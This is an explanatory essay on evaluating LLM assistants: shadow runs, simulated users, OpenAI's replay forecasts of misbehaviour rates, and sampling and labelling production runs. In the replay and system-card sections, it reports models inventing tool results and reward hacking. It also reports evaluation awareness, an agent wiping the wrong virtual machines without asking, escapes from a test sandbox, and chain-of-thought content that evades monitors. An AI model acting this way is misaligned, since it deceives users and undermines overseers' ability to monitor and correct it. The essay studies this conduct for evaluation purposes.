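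Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. The current assistant asks for the order number. The candidate finds the order in the customer's account and asks whether the customer would rather wait for the parcel, which is due tomorrow, or have a refund now. The customer sees only the current assistant's reply and answers with the order number, 4417.

The shop must decide which history the candidate should see. If it keeps the candidate's own reply, which asked the customer to choose between waiting and a refund, "4417" makes no sense as a response, and the candidate's next answer is useless as evidence. If it substitutes the current assistant's reply, the candidate looks up order 4417 and reports that the parcel is due tomorrow, just as the current assistant does. On the third turn, the customer agrees to wait, and both assistants wish the customer a good day.

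In the shadow log, the two systems differ only on the first turn, where a grader may slightly prefer the candidate. In a real conversation with the candidate, the customer might have taken the refund on the second turn. That would have been quicker for the customer and more expensive for the shop, but neither effect appears in the log.

The problem grows with the length of the conversation. If 30% of the candidate's replies would have changed the customer's next message, the recorded history still fits the candidate in 49% of conversations at the third turn (0.7²) and 4% at the tenth (0.7⁹). Most WildChat conversations end after one exchange, so the problem matters less for a general chatbot than for an agent that needs several steps to settle a complaint.

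Control systems have the same difficulty, including the communication networks for which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends shadow mode. If a candidate driving system running in shadow mode would have braked earlier, every later camera frame would show the car in a position the candidate would have avoided.

The post on tianpan.co goes too far in calling a shadow run a more expensive offline evaluation. It offers no measurements, and the Toronto trial is a counterexample, since live inputs exposed a complete failure that the offline test had missed. The post's practical advice is more moderate, which is that teams should require a good shadow result before going further but not treat it as sufficient grounds for a release.

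### Grading one turn at a time

One way to answer the objection is to make a narrower claim. At every turn, the shop gives the candidate the real history, including the current assistant's replies, and grades only its next answer. The shop then learns which system responds better to situations that the current one creates.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies this approach to the logs of a health-coaching assistant. It treats each turn as a separate choice of tool and style, and weights users' ratings to estimate how well a different way of choosing would have done. The paper does not claim to measure long-run value without bias. The weighting works only for choices that the old system sometimes made, so it can't score a new reply that no user has seen.

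Grading by turn can overrate a candidate that tends to stick to its own wrong answers, as the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment did. In a turn-by-turn shadow run, the team replaces the candidate's last reply with the current assistant's before each new turn, so the candidate never continues a conversation that contains its own mistakes.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

The shop could instead have a language model play the customer from the point where the replies differ. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reduces the computation this takes by reusing the shared beginning of a conversation and branching only at the turns where the agent's actions diverge. The result depends on how closely the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

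*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a popular benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People were often curt; 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of a GPT-4o simulator's. That simulator was also polite three times as often. Simulators tended to supply all the details at the start, which spares the agent the difficulty that Laban and Hayashi measured.

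Zhou and colleagues combine style, information, clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Telling one simulator about the known differences lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. The people were paid to play customers, so they may differ from customers who have really lost a parcel.

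The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer. Success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people take the customer's place on 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate on one task and there were only three tasks at each level of simulated success. The average gap between simulated and human results was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

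A simulator that is always too friendly could still rank two assistants correctly, because the bias would affect both, but only if it responds to the differences between them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether simulators do this, using 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Simulators wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one.

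| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (195 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It sometimes disputed the assistant even when the assistant endorsed the belief Luna was supposed to hold. Opus responded to the assistant's stance much as people did, but pushed back about twice as often. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model did the labelling, and there were no human labels to check it against Huang's definitions.

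Simulated users also seem to prolong conversations more than real users do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat conversations averaged 4.3 turns, while those from most prompted simulators averaged between 6 and 9. An instruction about length reduced the average to 4.5, so excess length is easy to correct.

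*PersonaForge* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. Annotators tried to tell real users from simulated ones and were right 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would give. But the test used only 64 transcripts, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the researchers had first matched the real and simulated transcripts on number of turns and formatting. A simulated transcript can also read naturally even if a real customer would have decided differently.

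The shop can check a simulator against its own records before relying on it, much as Huang did and as Chang and colleagues did with the simulator they trained on ChatBench. The shop takes conversations where the current assistant refused a refund and others where it agreed to one, has the simulator write the customer's next message, and compares how often simulated and real customers argue, accept or leave. If simulated customers react the same way to a refusal and an approval, the simulator can't help the shop choose between a strict assistant and a generous one.

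### Letting a few customers see the answers

Releasing the candidate to a few live users avoids the need to simulate them. The post on tianpan.co recommends showing the candidate's replies to a small share of users and measuring what they do next, such as asking again, giving up or coming back another day. Google describes expanding a canary release in steps as confidence grows. A shadow run beforehand can screen out candidates that crash, produce malformed output or try to refund the wrong order.

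A silent run can't measure effects that arise only when people see the output, such as satisfaction, reliance, or the extra disputes that a better assistant may attract. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. When researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all admissions. A silent run could have found both figures, but not whether nurses would begin to ignore the alerts or whether doctors would trust the model over their own correct judgment, which is known as automation bias. El Arab and colleagues report a probable case of automation bias in radiology, and another study in which AI help improved doctors' average performance but also led them to change some decisions for the worse.

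Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomized study in which 17 clinical research workers reviewed notes with and without their agent. With the agent, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes labelled entirely correctly rose somewhat. Agreement between reviewers on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the accuracy of their severity grades showed no clear improvement. The reviewers may have agreed more because they were all accepting the same suggestions, including the wrong ones.

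## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast a release

Unlike a live shadow run, replay lets a team test every new candidate on the same conversations. The team can also use the results to forecast how a candidate will behave after release. If a candidate writes an abusive reply in 40 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the team can publish that rate as a prediction and measure the rate again after the release.

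OpenAI has tried this on ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and ten colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. They studied safety failures, but OpenAI notes that the procedure could predict any property of a model's behavior, so the shop could use it to predict wrong refunds.

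### From a stored conversation to a predicted rate

The team randomly samples user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message. The candidate model then writes the next reply, running on software as close as possible to the live service. The team evaluates only that reply, so it doesn't need to predict how the user would have responded. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

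In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior missing from the team's list of known failures, and the team adds the important ones. The team then writes a grading prompt for each failure, freezes it, and has an LLM judge apply it to every reply. The share of replies that the judge flags for each failure is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. The team checks whether any failure was missing from the list, whether the known failures rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. If the graders changed in the meantime, the team couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the grading.

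Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were in use, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. Of the 20 failures on the list, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. For these nine, the judge also read the chain of thought, because a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't true.

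The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, the API, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses the difficult prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The other method assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

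In 13 cases covered by the difficult prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases also come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which Williams and colleagues analyzed retrospectively. Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

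OpenAI forecast 60 rates, one per category for each of three releases. Predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because failures that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecast and realized rates is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast instead gives 0.87, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

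The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. Replay was more accurate than the old rate in the first four rows and less accurate in the last three.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
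| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered their main comparisons for GPT-5.4, meaning they filed the predictions and the scoring method before they saw the results. They filed one set of forecasts before the release and a revised set on 20 April 2026, after making the replay more realistic. The model was public by then, but they did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

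The score measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. For K flagged replies in a sample of N and a predicted rate p, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N, and lower is better. Forecast errors on common failures receive the largest penalties. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and its penalty was about 40 times that of the forecast for extremism, which was 3.5 times too low.

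By this score, replay did better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that replay predicts rates better. A few categories determine the average. Replay did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and its advantage on lying about tools was almost as large as its shortfall on fabricated facts. A copying error briefly hid this result. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look less accurate as predictions than they were.

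They point out that replay did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These changes matter most for a release decision, but the comparison favors replay, because a method that assumes no change is bound to be off by at least that factor in those categories. Nobody knows before the release which categories they will be. Where rates changed less, replay did better in only 3 of 9 categories.

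Replay beat the difficult prompts on the nine categories they share (p = 0.047). The p-value comes from swapping the two methods' scores within categories in all 512 possible ways, 24 of which favored replay on average at least as strongly as the real data did. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts filed before the release, p was 0.13.

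The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline to compare replay against. To turn a score on them into a rate, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line for that category predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. Replay predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

### The miss on calculator hacking

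Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to add up some figures. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator, then behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the traffic they studied. They later ran their audit on a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have exposed the behavior before release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear after a rate of 11.0 with GPT-5.2, but the rate more than tripled.

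Chance cannot explain a miss of that size. The study drew about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's period. The predicted rate amounts to three or four cases in that many replays, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay prefixes recorded while it was in use. Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's real behavior isolates the error caused by differences in the replay environment, such as tools that respond differently. Comparing the same replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's prefixes isolates the error caused by changes in what users ask. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older prefixes inflate it by 1.5 times, the forecast will be 0.75 times the true rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

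The environment caused most of the large errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between how their replay software and the live service generated replies. They have since corrected it.

This is encouraging for replay, because a developer can fix its own software but can't know in advance what users will ask. However, each GPT-5 model differed only modestly from the one before. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a release that lets people do something new. For example, if the shop gets better at handling disputes, customers may bring it more of them.

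For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period to even out seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent traffic would probably have worked better.

### How rare a failure the audit can find

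Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misalignment above a certain frequency. To test this, they ran the audit on about 700,000 real conversations after the release. They assumed the audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least 10 times in the sample.

They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate θ at which a sample of 700,000 has at most a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than 10 cases:

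P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 at rate θ) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

A failure that occurs 20 times on average will occur fewer than 10 times in about 0.5% of samples. The threshold is therefore 20 / 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000 (0.0029%). The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption holds, GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misalignment more common than this threshold in this part of ChatGPT's traffic.

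This is a strong assumption. The main evidence for it is that the audit identified calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior that OpenAI already knew about. If the audit detected only half of all cases and needed ten detections, the threshold would double.

Smaller samples can rule out only more common failures. By the same rule, replaying 200,000 conversations before a release would reliably expose only new failures that affect at least 1 in 10,000 conversations. OpenAI gives a looser limit, saying that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. But 37% of samples of 200,000 would miss a failure that occurs at exactly that rate. If the shop replays 10,000 conversations, its threshold will be 1 in 500. Estimating the rate of much rarer failures requires choosing inputs that make them more likely, then correcting for that choice.

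### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with real users, which would make a forecast too optimistic. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each full conversation transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the original chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

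The detector classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, from mathematics competitions to coding tasks, the same way. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs on tests designed to catch scheming or cheating. Explicit statements about being tested occurred in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on the same tests. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

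The near-equal detector rates don't prove that replayed conversations are indistinguishable from real ones. The detector classified one conversation at a time, and both kinds contained real users' messages. A harder test would have the detector choose between the real and replayed endings of the same conversation.

A more basic objection is that detectors may respond to a prompt's format. Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this objection on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. She trained linear probes on the model's internal activity to separate benchmark questions from people's messages to chatbots, then had another model rewrite those messages as multiple-choice or structured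 word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational test items. An academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect.

Devbunova trained a new probe on examples in which format no longer indicated the answer, and this probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. So the model's activity may contain some information about context as well as format. But the new probe may just have learned to recognize the one dataset that supplied all the conversational test items. The probe in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* is open to the same objection.

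Devbunova's result doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's detector, because the detector is a language model reading text. But the detector's near-perfect score on traditional tests may show little more than that those tests have a recognizable format. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 identified them as likely tests while answering, which is what would distort its behavior. The chain-of-thought measures come closer to showing this, and they still show a large gap between alignment tests and real use. Replay avoids the format problem because it keeps the users' own wording.

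### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of those calls read or change files and servers outside the conversation. As with the shop's order lookups and refunds, the data may have changed by the time of the test, and a candidate with live access could do real damage. Rebuilding the original files and servers exactly is often impossible.

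Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate sends a command, this tool simulator writes the response the real tool would have given. They gave the simulator four aids, each with a rough equivalent in the shop.

| Aid | How it helps | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeated calls get the recorded result, including any outage | Orders that the current assistant looked up |
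| The code as it stood at the time | The simulator can run commands in the copy and return real results | A copy of the order database from that day |
| A searchable store of past tool calls | It shows what each tool's responses normally look like | Past confirmations from the refund system |
| Read-only access to outside services | It shows what a request would probably have returned | The courier's tracking service |

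They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, while it ran on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each task with simulated tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the real ending and the replayed one in random order and had to pick the real one. It mistook the replayed ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

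A better judge might still find differences. The original run is also least useful when the candidate takes a new path, which is when its behavior is hardest to predict. In a second check, more relevant to forecasting, GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks. Its rates of misaligned behavior were close to those in the real runs, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars".

### Forecasts without access to private logs

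Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts missed the real rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

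Replay is more useful to outsiders than those figures suggest. Outsiders normally don't know how often the previous model misbehaved in production, so they can't use the simple method that replay did not outperform inside OpenAI.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few categories, the test could easily have missed a real effect. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its conversations were with older versions of ChatGPT. It can't represent the work of coding agents.

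### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI first published replay forecasts as a pilot in March 2026, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*. It predicted that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000, about 1.4 times the forecast. Their revised forecast of 36.5 was less accurate, and GPT-5.2's old rate of 56.0 was closer to the measured rate than either forecast. The comparison with the pilot is rough because OpenAI had changed its replay software in between.

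For the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The replay also predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected false alarms caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations before the replay. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases".

No published check compares the forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company had changed its replay software too much for a fair comparison. The new forecast for harassment, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000, down from 56 for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI replayed both models with the new software, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the fall must come from changes in measurement. Freezing the graders is meant to prevent this problem.

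For GPT-5.6, OpenAI put more weight on comparing one replay with another, which cancels any bias that affects both models equally. OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task. It tested for significance at a 10% threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so with 20 categories, chance alone could produce about two significant findings. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic to check the environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

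One forecast from that card does have a reported outcome. In replays of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When staff began using Sol, OpenAI's monitoring found increases of similar size. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others and wiped work from them without asking. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of an early version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the previous model's traffic.

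OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed forecast of this kind. Sol and the new model, Astra, each redid the last part of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) for serious misbehavior. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a split that uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 tries. The card's chapters on model safety and alignment contain no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT traffic and don't revisit the forecasts made for GPT-5.6.

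The fall from 73 to 34 warrants caution. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags without the tasks where either model showed this awareness, but leaving those tasks out removes only the awareness that the models put into words. OpenAI considers the direct comparison of endings more informative, because a mix of models produced the original runs. In that comparison, the judge mistook Astra's replayed ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat worse than the 49.5% in the earlier study.

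The monitor also relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall may therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitor could no longer detect. OpenAI's tests indicate that many of the most destructive actions would be recognizable without the chain of thought, but subtler deception might not be.

Serious misbehavior was much more common in situations that testers had chosen to provoke it. In unusually hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, Sol at its highest reasoning setting attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a different simulated exercise, where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to have been left reachable by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs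 when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Staff rarely give a coding agent tasks like these, so a replay of their ordinary work is unlikely to include one.

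## Sampling and labelling production runs

To check its forecasts, OpenAI had to measure how often each new model misbehaved in production. A team without a forecast needs the same measurement. To get it, the team samples production runs and labels which ones failed, and either step can distort the result.

### Two reasons to draw a sample

The shop may sample conversations for either of two purposes, and a sample that suits one usually suits the other badly. It may want to know what share of its assistant's conversations go wrong, so that it can compare this month with last month, or it may want to find failures to repair and add to its evaluation set.

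The simplest way to estimate the share is to take a uniform sample, in which every conversation is equally likely to be selected. The failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in production. But uniform sampling wastes effort when failures are rare. At GPT-5.4's rate of about 63 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no violations about half the time.

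A team that wants examples of failures should look where failures are likely. In complaint-triggered sampling, staff label the conversations that customers complained about. This takes little effort and produces many real failures, but it misses the ones customers don't notice, such as when a customer is given the wrong returns deadline and never finds out.

In uncertainty-based sampling, staff label the runs on which an LLM judge is least confident. Their labels settle these uncertain cases, but staff never see the runs on which the judge is confidently wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, in which a tool estimates how likely each output is to be poor and uses the estimates to choose which one a person grades next.

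Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups and draws a chosen number from each. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, sorted recorded reasoning into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether it matched a stereotype, then took more of the incorrect ones. A stratified sample can provide extra examples from selected groups and still be used to estimate rates across all production runs, if the team knows how common each group is in production and corrects for the unequal sampling.

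### Weighting a sample that contains too many complaints

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations in a month and customers complain about 2,000 of them. Staff label a random 500 of the complaints and a random 500 of the other conversations. They find failures in 150 of the 500 complaints (30%) and 5 of the 500 others (1%).

Dividing 155 failures by 1,000 labels gives 15.5%, which is about ten times too high, because complaints are half the sample but only 2% of the traffic. Each labelled complaint stands for 2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 conversations, and each of the others stands for 98,000 ÷ 500 = 196. Statisticians call these numbers survey weights. A run's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. The weighted total is 150 × 4 + 5 × 196 = 1,580 failures, so the prevalence is about 1.6%. (The arithmetic resembles importance weighting of an old test set, but here the team chose the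 selection chances and knows them exactly.)

About 62% of the estimated failures happened in conversations without a complaint. If the shop had labelled only conversations with complaints, it would have learned that these contributed 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate, but it would have learned nothing about the other 98% of traffic.

The table compares four ways to spend 1,000 labels, assuming that the true failure rates are 30% and 1%.

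| Conversations labelled | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawn uniformly | 16 | 0.39 points |
| 500 complaints and 500 others | 155 | 0.44 points |
| 86 complaints and 914 others | 35 | 0.34 points |
| 1,000 complaints | 300 | No estimate possible |

The even split yields ten times as many failures as the uniform sample, but its estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise. Almost all of its uncertainty comes from the five failures among the other conversations, because one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.2 points. The split in the third row gives the smallest standard error. It follows a standard rule that allocates labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. To apply the rule, the shop would need rough estimates of both failure rates, which it could get from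 a small pilot.

Weighting can also correct the bias in a sample selected by judge uncertainty. If staff label every run with a low-confidence judge score and a random 1% of the rest, each run in that 1% gets a weight of 100. Weighting can't correct the bias if staff label only the low-confidence runs, because the sample then has no runs to represent the rest.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

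Labels are only useful if different people would apply them in the same way. "The reply promised a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow" requires much less judgment from the annotator than "the reply was unhelpful." To test the written criteria, a team has two people label the same runs independently and measures how often they agree.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything fine will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

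κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected if each person had assigned labels at random while keeping their own total for each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so they agreed on 72 of the 80 (90%). By chance, both would have flagged the same conversation 2.1% of the time and passed the same one 72.1% of the time, so the expected chance agreement, Pₑ, is 0.742. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or 0.61. That counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, but with so few defects the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83.

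When failures are rare, kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts had an overall kappa of 0.067, with almost all their labels being "correct". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares how LLM judges and people label rule-breaking by coding agents, also reports values near zero. Both papers attribute these low values mainly to the imbalance in labels.

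That explanation can hide real disagreement between annotators. If two annotators each flag 16 of 1,000 runs, with 8 in common, they agree on 98.4% of the runs, but kappa is only 0.49 and each missed half of what the other flagged. For rare failures, the overlap between the two lists is easier to interpret than either statistic.

### Criteria that change during labelling

People often don't know what they are looking for until they have read some outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners write automatic checks for a system that extracts the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns.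 One gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out the criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether their criteria would have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because new inputs and new models keep producing cases that nobody had considered.

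Later work suggests that some apparent drift is inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The average rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the importance they gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that standards moved in one direction.

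A team can measure such inconsistency by adding repeated items to the labelling queue. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 of them, and the other to 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. If the shop's staff labelled March's conversations on one day and April's on another, they could mistake a similar rise for a decline in the assistant's quality. Mixing the conversations from both months in random order would spread the drift evenly over both.

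Changing the criteria often improves them. The *BiasTrace* annotators labelled 12 examples and refined their guidelines before labelling the 100 they used to test a judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) automates this by adding grading criteria as new errors appear.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how comparing errors across models can help find criteria that need work. One language model confused two categories in twelve documents, and a different model gave eight of those documents the same wrong label. Errors that recur across models suggest that the written instructions or the reference labels are at fault. The shop can revise its criteria after a pilot and then freeze them. If it changes them later, it has to relabel some older runs before it can compare results from different months.

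### Correcting a judge's count

An LLM judge can label all 100,000 conversations, but it will miss some failures and raise some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of failed runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound runs that it passes. The team estimates both from runs that people have also labelled.

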